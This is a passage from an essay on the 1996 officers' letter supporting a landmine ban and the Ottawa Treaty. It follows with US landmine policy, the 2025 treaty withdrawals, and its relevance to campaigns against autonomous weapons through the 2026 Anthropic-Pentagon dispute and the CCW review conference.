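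### Ottawa and Oslo

The treaty grew out of frustration with the CCW, where a few governments could hold up everyone else. On 19 January 1996, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland began talks with the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines about another route, according to Kirkey in *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*. When the CCW conference ended on 3 May, Canada said it would call its own meeting. In Ottawa that October, it challenged governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban.

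American officials wanted any declaration from Ottawa to be non-binding. One State Department participant told Kirkey that a deadline such as 2000 was "wholly artificial". Clinton preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that included Russia and China, but after six months it had not put mines on its agenda. Meanwhile 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels in favour of a comprehensive ban by the end of 1997. The Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban* records that thirteen of NATO's sixteen members were among them.

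The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo at the last moment. Clinton explained its two demands in his *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). He wanted a transition period, which would have run to 2006, so that the Pentagon could replace the antipersonnel mines it relied on, especially in Korea. He also wanted to keep American antitank systems. Nearly all the self-destructing ones came packed with antipersonnel mines, so the treaty would ban the whole package.

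Clinton complained that the treaty explicitly allowed other countries' antitank mines, which were protected by anti-handling devices instead of antipersonnel mines. Human Rights Watch called this a fallacy. The treaty allowed such a device only if it went off when somebody deliberately tampered with the mine, whereas a soldier or a child could set off the American antipersonnel mines by accident. The distinction makes sense, but Human Rights Watch conceded that the parties had not yet settled what counted as deliberate tampering.

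The other delegations refused both requests. On 17 September Clinton announced that he could not "in good conscience" sign. He said the Joint Chiefs had modified their position three times to help him reach agreement, and that he could not compromise the safety of American troops. He ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives so that it could stop using even smart mines outside Korea by 2003, and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. Jones, his new adviser on mines, was to help ensure that the Pentagon carried out the order.

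In Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines*, a retired four-star general gave a shorter explanation, "He couldn't take on the Chiefs." Time added that the Senate would never have ratified the treaty against their advice. This seems right, and it shows how little the retired officers' support had freed Clinton to act. They could defend him in the newspapers but not deliver the two-thirds Senate vote a treaty needs. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa without the United States.

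### What the letter gave the treaty

The 1996 letter played at most a small part in this. The eight governments had started talking more than two months before it appeared, and Canada took the decisive risk of setting a date. The campaign provided research from mined countries, pressed governments at home and made a demand that anyone could understand. The ICRC contributed its authority and Blagden's study, whose endorsers came from many of the countries that were deciding whether to sign.

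Troxell thought the Ottawa Process was a dangerous way to make security policy, but he gave the campaign full credit for its success, which he attributed to good publicity, e-mail, the help of Diana, Princess of Wales, and the simplicity of asking for a total ban. He did not mention the 1996 letter. The Institute for Policy Studies likewise credited more than 1,000 non-governmental groups and the governments that worked with them.

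The letter gave campaigners something to quote. A 1997 article published by the Carter Center cited Schwarzkopf and the other signatories as evidence that influential soldiers were turning against the mines. The letter may have reassured some allied governments that a ban was respectable, but there is no sign that it changed any government's position. The officers had written to the US president, but his government did not join the treaty.

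### American policy after 1997

In May 1998 the White House told Leahy that the United States would sign the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if it had found and fielded suitable alternatives by then, including for the mixed antitank systems. In return Congress let the president waive the one-year moratorium on use that Leahy had gotten into law in 1996. Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch in 2000 that 2006 was only an "objective" and that the search for alternatives to the mixed systems had no deadline.

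By December 2001, 124 members of Congress had heard that the Pentagon wanted to drop the promise, and they wrote to President George W. Bush to object, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Urged to Redirect Landmine Policy Review* (2002). Bush dropped the promise anyway. His February 2004 policy, summarised by the Heritage Foundation, ended the use of all long-lasting mines, including antitank mines, after 2010 but set no end date for self-destructing ones. This was close to what the 24 generals had asked for in 1997.

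President Obama moved closer to the treaty in 2014 by banning the production and acquisition of antipersonnel mines and confining their use to Korea. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Trump administration lifted those limits in 2020 and let regional commanders decide on use without asking the president or the defense secretary. President Biden largely restored Obama's policy in 2022, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *U.S. Landmine Policy*. The Heritage Foundation (2022) objected that Biden had overridden the military's professional views, and urged Congress to block money for destroying the stockpile. In November 2024 Biden approved a transfer of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth revoked the 2022 limits in December 2025.

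### The withdrawals of 2025

No country had left the treaty until 2025. That March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, citing the growing threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland announced on 1 April that it would leave too. Withdrawal takes effect six months after formal notice, and the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

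Serving officers helped to start the process. General Janne Jaakkola, the head of Finland's armed forces, had raised the question publicly in late 2024, pointing to the war in Ukraine. Finland argued, much as Troxell had about Korea, that a small army had to hold a long border against a neighbour willing to attack with large numbers of infantry. Russian minefields had also helped to stall Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, and Blagden's 26 conflicts included nothing quite like that. But the Russian minefields also held antitank mines, so it is hard to say what the antipersonnel mines added.

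Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. The treaty's terms prevented Ukraine from leaving in the middle of a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for. In late 2026 the five countries were still outside the treaty, as were the United States, Russia and China.

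## Military voices on autonomous weapons, and the letter as a precedent

The Mine Ban Treaty dealt with a weapon that explodes when someone steps on it. In 2013 the parties to the CCW took up weapons that use sensors and software to find their targets. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Defense Department had defined an autonomous weapon in 2012 as one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A commander may choose where and when to use the weapon, but nobody approves each attack.

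Read literally, this wording nearly covers landmines, but the Defense Department's policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, excludes mines by name. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* classes mines as automated weapons, which always follow the same fixed instruction. An autonomous weapon has to classify what its sensors detect, so it might spare a civilian whom a mine would kill, but its behaviour is also harder to predict.

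Opponents of autonomous weapons want governments to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) applied that requirement to each attack. In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a serving US Army colonel, defined the phrase more fully, writing that an operator must understand the situation and be able to interpret what the system is doing and step in, and that somebody must be clearly accountable. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets a looser standard. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" could allow a commander to exercise all of that judgement before launch.

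### How campaigners recruit soldiers

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that leads the campaign for a treaty, has tried to win over soldiers for years. Its *2020 Campaigners Kit* has a chapter called "Engaging Military Personnel", a few pages after one on organising letters from scientists. In it, John MacBride and Lode Dewaegheneire call retired officers "door knockers", presumably because a defence ministry will listen to a former colleague when it might refuse to hear an activist. They take their models from landmine work and advise campaigners to act before armies acquire the weapon. American experience with mines supports that advice, since by 1996 the service chiefs already had war plans and munitions to defend.

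Both men came to the campaign through disarmament work. MacBride served in the Canadian Army from 1969 to 2002, according to Just Security's *John MacBride*, and then advised Canada's foreign ministry on disarmament until 2013. He was deputy leader of Canada's delegation at the Dublin negotiations on the cluster munitions ban. Dewaegheneire, a helicopter pilot, spent more than thirty years in the Belgian Air Force and advised Belgium's delegation to the UN in Geneva. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, worked for the 1996 letter's organisers, VVAF, in 1996 and 1997, according to Just Security's *Mary Wareham*.

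MacBride also wrote an open letter for serving and retired personnel to sign. Mines Action Canada's *The military personnel's call for a ban on autonomous weapons* contains the text and translations into more than a dozen languages. MacBride argues that a soldier deciding whether to fire draws on training, experience and an understanding of the situation, while a machine would rely on programming "likely developed in a sterile laboratory years before". He adds that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. The signatories call for a ban on developing, deploying and using weapons that decide autonomously whether to use violence.

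MacBride is more candid about military usefulness than the fifteen officers of 1996, who said that mines were not essential. He accepts that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives if the enemy had none, but writes that "if one side has them so does another". Through a drafting error, one sentence expresses concern that machines "are capable" of reliably telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. He plainly meant the opposite, and Stop Killer Robots reproduced the sentence uncorrected.

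Mines Action Canada reports 53 endorsements of the letter but gives no date or list of signatories. That is more than three times the number who signed the 1996 letter, but the earlier signatories included Schwarzkopf, whom New York Times readers knew. Without names or ranks, officials cannot judge how much command experience the 53 have.

### A precedent that campaigners seldom cite

Campaigners usually cite the landmine ban without mentioning the 1996 letter. Amnesty International (2020) wrote, "Campaigns like this have won before!" and listed the treaties on mines, cluster bombs, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Military and killer robots*, written for soldiers, compares the advantages claimed for autonomous weapons to those once claimed for landmines, but leaves out the American officers who had disputed the claims about landmines. Bell, writing for the US Army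 War College, devoted a full case study to landmines and credited the International Campaign to Ban Landmines with publicising the crisis, but he did not mention the letter either. MacBride's open letter does not refer to landmines.

So none of them makes a specific claim for the 1996 letter. They may have forgotten it, or they may have noticed that President Clinton, to whom it was addressed, did not sign the treaty. How useful the letter would be to them as a precedent depends on how similar the cases of landmines and autonomous weapons are.

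### Testing the comparison

The best argument for the comparison is the letter's exemption for Claymores that a soldier fires. Stop Killer Robots similarly does not object to weapons under meaningful human control, or to robots that dispose of bombs. The officers gave other reasons for their ban, mainly the harm to civilians, but the rule they endorsed depended on whether a person decides to fire.

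The timing is much less similar. By 1996 armies had used antipersonnel mines for decades, and surgeons in Cambodia had logbooks full of mine injuries. MacBride was writing about a weapon that he said no country had yet fielded. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* answers this objection by citing the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers agreed at Vienna. Experts had warned that such lasers would cost no more than a rifle and that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch thinks these warnings helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

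The ban on blinding lasers is a good precedent for acting early, but those lasers are a fairly narrow category, while autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to a missile, a drone or a gun. The Cipher Brief pointed out in 2017 that armies had used homing munitions since the Second World War and that many countries had automatic systems to shoot down incoming missiles. Governments had no agreed definition of what they were supposed to ban. Human Rights Watch replies that a ban would cover only fully autonomous weapons and would leave remote-controlled drones and civilian robotics alone, but governments would still have to agree on where full autonomy begins.

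The premise that nobody has the weapon is also out of date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that such weapons "exist now" and that armies were using them in current conflicts. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, says that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep a human in the process. A ban would have to govern how soldiers use such a weapon, because the hardware would be the same with or without a human in the process. The guide's advice to act early may therefore have come too late for some armies.

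The signatories also had the authority of experience. Hollingsworth could judge the need for mines in Korea from his own command there. By contrast, few Western officers have led troops alongside autonomous weapons, so most are judging weapons they have not used. Stop Killer Robots instead appeals to the chain of command, which every officer knows. It argues that if a weapon picks its own target, the commander no longer determines where, when or against whom the army uses force, and that after a mistake nobody can say whether the cause was the programming, the commander or an enemy hack. It cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 refused to believe a computer warning of an American nuclear attack.

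Officers can speak with authority about command, but the campaign goes too far when it assumes that no commander would want to "cede control on the battlefield" to an autonomous weapon. Commanders already give up some control whenever they fire a homing missile, and several retired officers want more autonomy in weapons.

The comparison with landmines mostly works against the campaigners on the question of substitutes. In 1996 the officers could point to the many other weapons American forces had. The obvious substitute for an autonomous drone is a drone flown by radio, but an enemy can jam the signal. Stop Killer Robots replies that armies can have better precision without giving up human control, and that hackers could disrupt or take over an autonomous weapon. Neither reply addresses jamming, since an autonomous drone can keep attacking after its operator has lost contact. Bell, who favours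 strict controls, would allow limited autonomous responses when communications fail, under conditions programmed in advance. Like Clinton's exception for Korea, this would permit the weapon where it is most useful.

Mines also stay in the ground after the soldiers leave, which was the main argument against them, whereas a drone runs out of power. Bell still sees landmines as a warning against weapons that escape human control once an army has deployed them. He recommends limits on how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may operate, with fail-safes in case those limits break down. But self-destructing mines had a time limit too, and 24 retired generals defended them in 1997 partly for that reason. An army that accepted Bell's limits would largely meet the objection about lasting harm while keeping the weapon.

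Campaigners therefore rely more on arguments about other dangers. They expect autonomous weapons to make wars easier to start, to spread to armed groups, and to be used in policing and at borders. Human Rights Watch adds that software cannot read the tone of voice or body language that may show a fighter is surrendering. Some of this is quite likely, but these are forecasts, and campaigners have no evidence comparable to the Cambodian logbooks to show a general who doubts them.

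The fifteen officers denied that a landmine ban was a "slippery slope", so anyone who cites their letter in support of another ban is using it for a purpose they disclaimed. Amnesty's list of later treaties makes this worse with a military audience, because it suggests that one ban did lead to others. A campaigner could reasonably answer that the officers were describing the weapons of 1996 and could not have had autonomous drones in mind, but would then be conceding that the officers never endorsed the general principle.

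### Whether a ban would hold

General Sir Richard Barrons, who led Britain's Joint Forces Command until 2016, thought autonomous weapons were coming whatever governments agreed. He told the Daily Telegraph in August 2017 that countries under pressure would probably flout a ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Autonomous weapon systems are "bound to come", warns former UK defence chief*. He said Britain would never choose full autonomy, but other countries "don't have the same value struggle". He listed the attractions as performance, cost and saving soldiers' lives. He asked why an army would make "a 19-year-old with a rifle" go into a house first when it could send a machine.

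A remotely controlled machine could search the house just as well, which weakens the example. Barrons's point about compliance is harder to answer. He and MacBride both assume that if one side has autonomous weapons, the other will too. MacBride concludes that neither side gains and both should agree to a ban. Barrons expects the other side to cheat, in which case the army that complies loses soldiers. They disagree about whether a ban would work, and experience commanding troops does not settle that question.

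The historical record of weapons bans is mixed. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* called a ban "symbolic at best", since only law-abiding countries would obey it. The Cipher Brief considered the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers largely successful, though it noted that even successful bans had cheats. It also warned that a ban on autonomous weapons might stop law-abiding countries from using automation to defend themselves. Human Rights Watch argued that the stigma created by the ban on blinding lasers might help explain why even countries that hadn't joined it had never used them.

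Bell gives a less comfortable example. Before the First World War, the rules of naval war required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned these rules in 1915. The United States supported restoring them between the wars, then waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Bell blames vague treaties and weak enforcement, and wants precise rules for autonomous weapons. But the old rules were fairly precise. Navies broke them because a submarine that surfaced to obey them could easily be sunk. A commander who had lost contact with drones because of jamming would be similarly tempted to break the rules.

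Other officers think the whole debate focuses on the wrong issue. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the US Marine Corps said that military uses of AI would be more varied and less dramatic than supporters of a ban imagine.

### Retired officers and the Anthropic dispute

In early 2026 a contract dispute drew more retired American officers into the argument. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the company designated a "supply chain risk", a label that bars the department's staff and contractors from using a company's products. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Hegseth quickly signed a deal with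 a competitor, OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use".

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote that "everyone loses in the end", according to Fortune (2026). Marcus's *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions* reprinted a stronger statement, in which Shanahan said that nobody should consider putting any large language model, "in its current form", into a fully lethal autonomous weapon, and called the idea "ludicrous". He is probably this debate's closest equivalent to the 1996 signatories, because he had run the work he was criticising. But he objected to the reliability of existing models, and that objection will weaken as they improve. Anthropic itself said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

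On 5 March, 35 people wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) lists eight retired generals and admirals among them, including Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Admiral William Owens. The group wrote that AI should not power weapons that select and engage targets without human oversight, and that this view was not a fringe position. They asked Congress to set the limits by law.

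This is the recent statement most like the 1996 letter, because senior retired officers publicly backed a limit that the Pentagon was resisting. But the two differ greatly. Most of the recent signatories were civilians, they did not ask for a treaty, and their main complaint was that the government was punishing an American company. They also wrote that the United States was in an AI race it "cannot afford to lose".

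A court brief the same month had even less to do with weapons. Its 22 signatories, former military chiefs and civilian service secretaries, accused Hegseth of "retribution against a private company" (Newsday, 2026). They argued that the designation could hurt readiness by cutting troops off from the best technology, according to the summary in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026). Opponents of a mine ban had also appealed to troop safety in 1997. The brief does not show that all 22 signatories support limits on autonomous weapons.

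Not all commentary from retired officers concerned restraint. Robert Dees, a retired major general who had served with US Forces Korea, wrote in *A retired general's warning* (2026) that America could not fight an AI arms race on technology it did not control. Among serving commanders, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the war with Iran that AI was sifting data for his staff but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was describing his command's practice, which a later commander could change.

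### Washington and Geneva in 2026

American policy was already moving towards looser limits. Human Rights Watch said that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had "apparently" dropped the requirement for appropriate human judgement. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Small Wars Journal (2026) wrote that the rewrite might relax the human-judgement requirement for non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

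A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would protect American troops and allies if it shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement. Like the officers of 1996, Gallego was arguing that a badly controlled weapon endangers the side that uses it. In July a Senate panel approved rules that would finally define human judgement, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record how it chose its targets. They would bind the Pentagon more tightly than the 2023 directive did, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

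The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Most governments wanted to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two o'clock it still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three it no longer mentioned negotiation or prohibitions, and the delegates agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text during the week, though by his account the last objections came from Russia. The 128 member countries will continue talks until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

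Campaigners for a mine ban were in a similar position in May 1996, and Canada responded by taking the negotiations elsewhere. Løvold thinks governments serious about autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) had already argued that earlier treaties reduced suffering without the signatures of all the major military powers. That was true of mines, because many of the victims lived in countries that could join the treaty and clear their own land. The precedent is less reassuring for autonomous weapons, because the countries most likely to build and use them are among those most likely to stay out. A treaty without those countries would still need the consent of defence ministries in the countries that did join, and a retired Canadian or Belgian officer may be more useful there than an American general.
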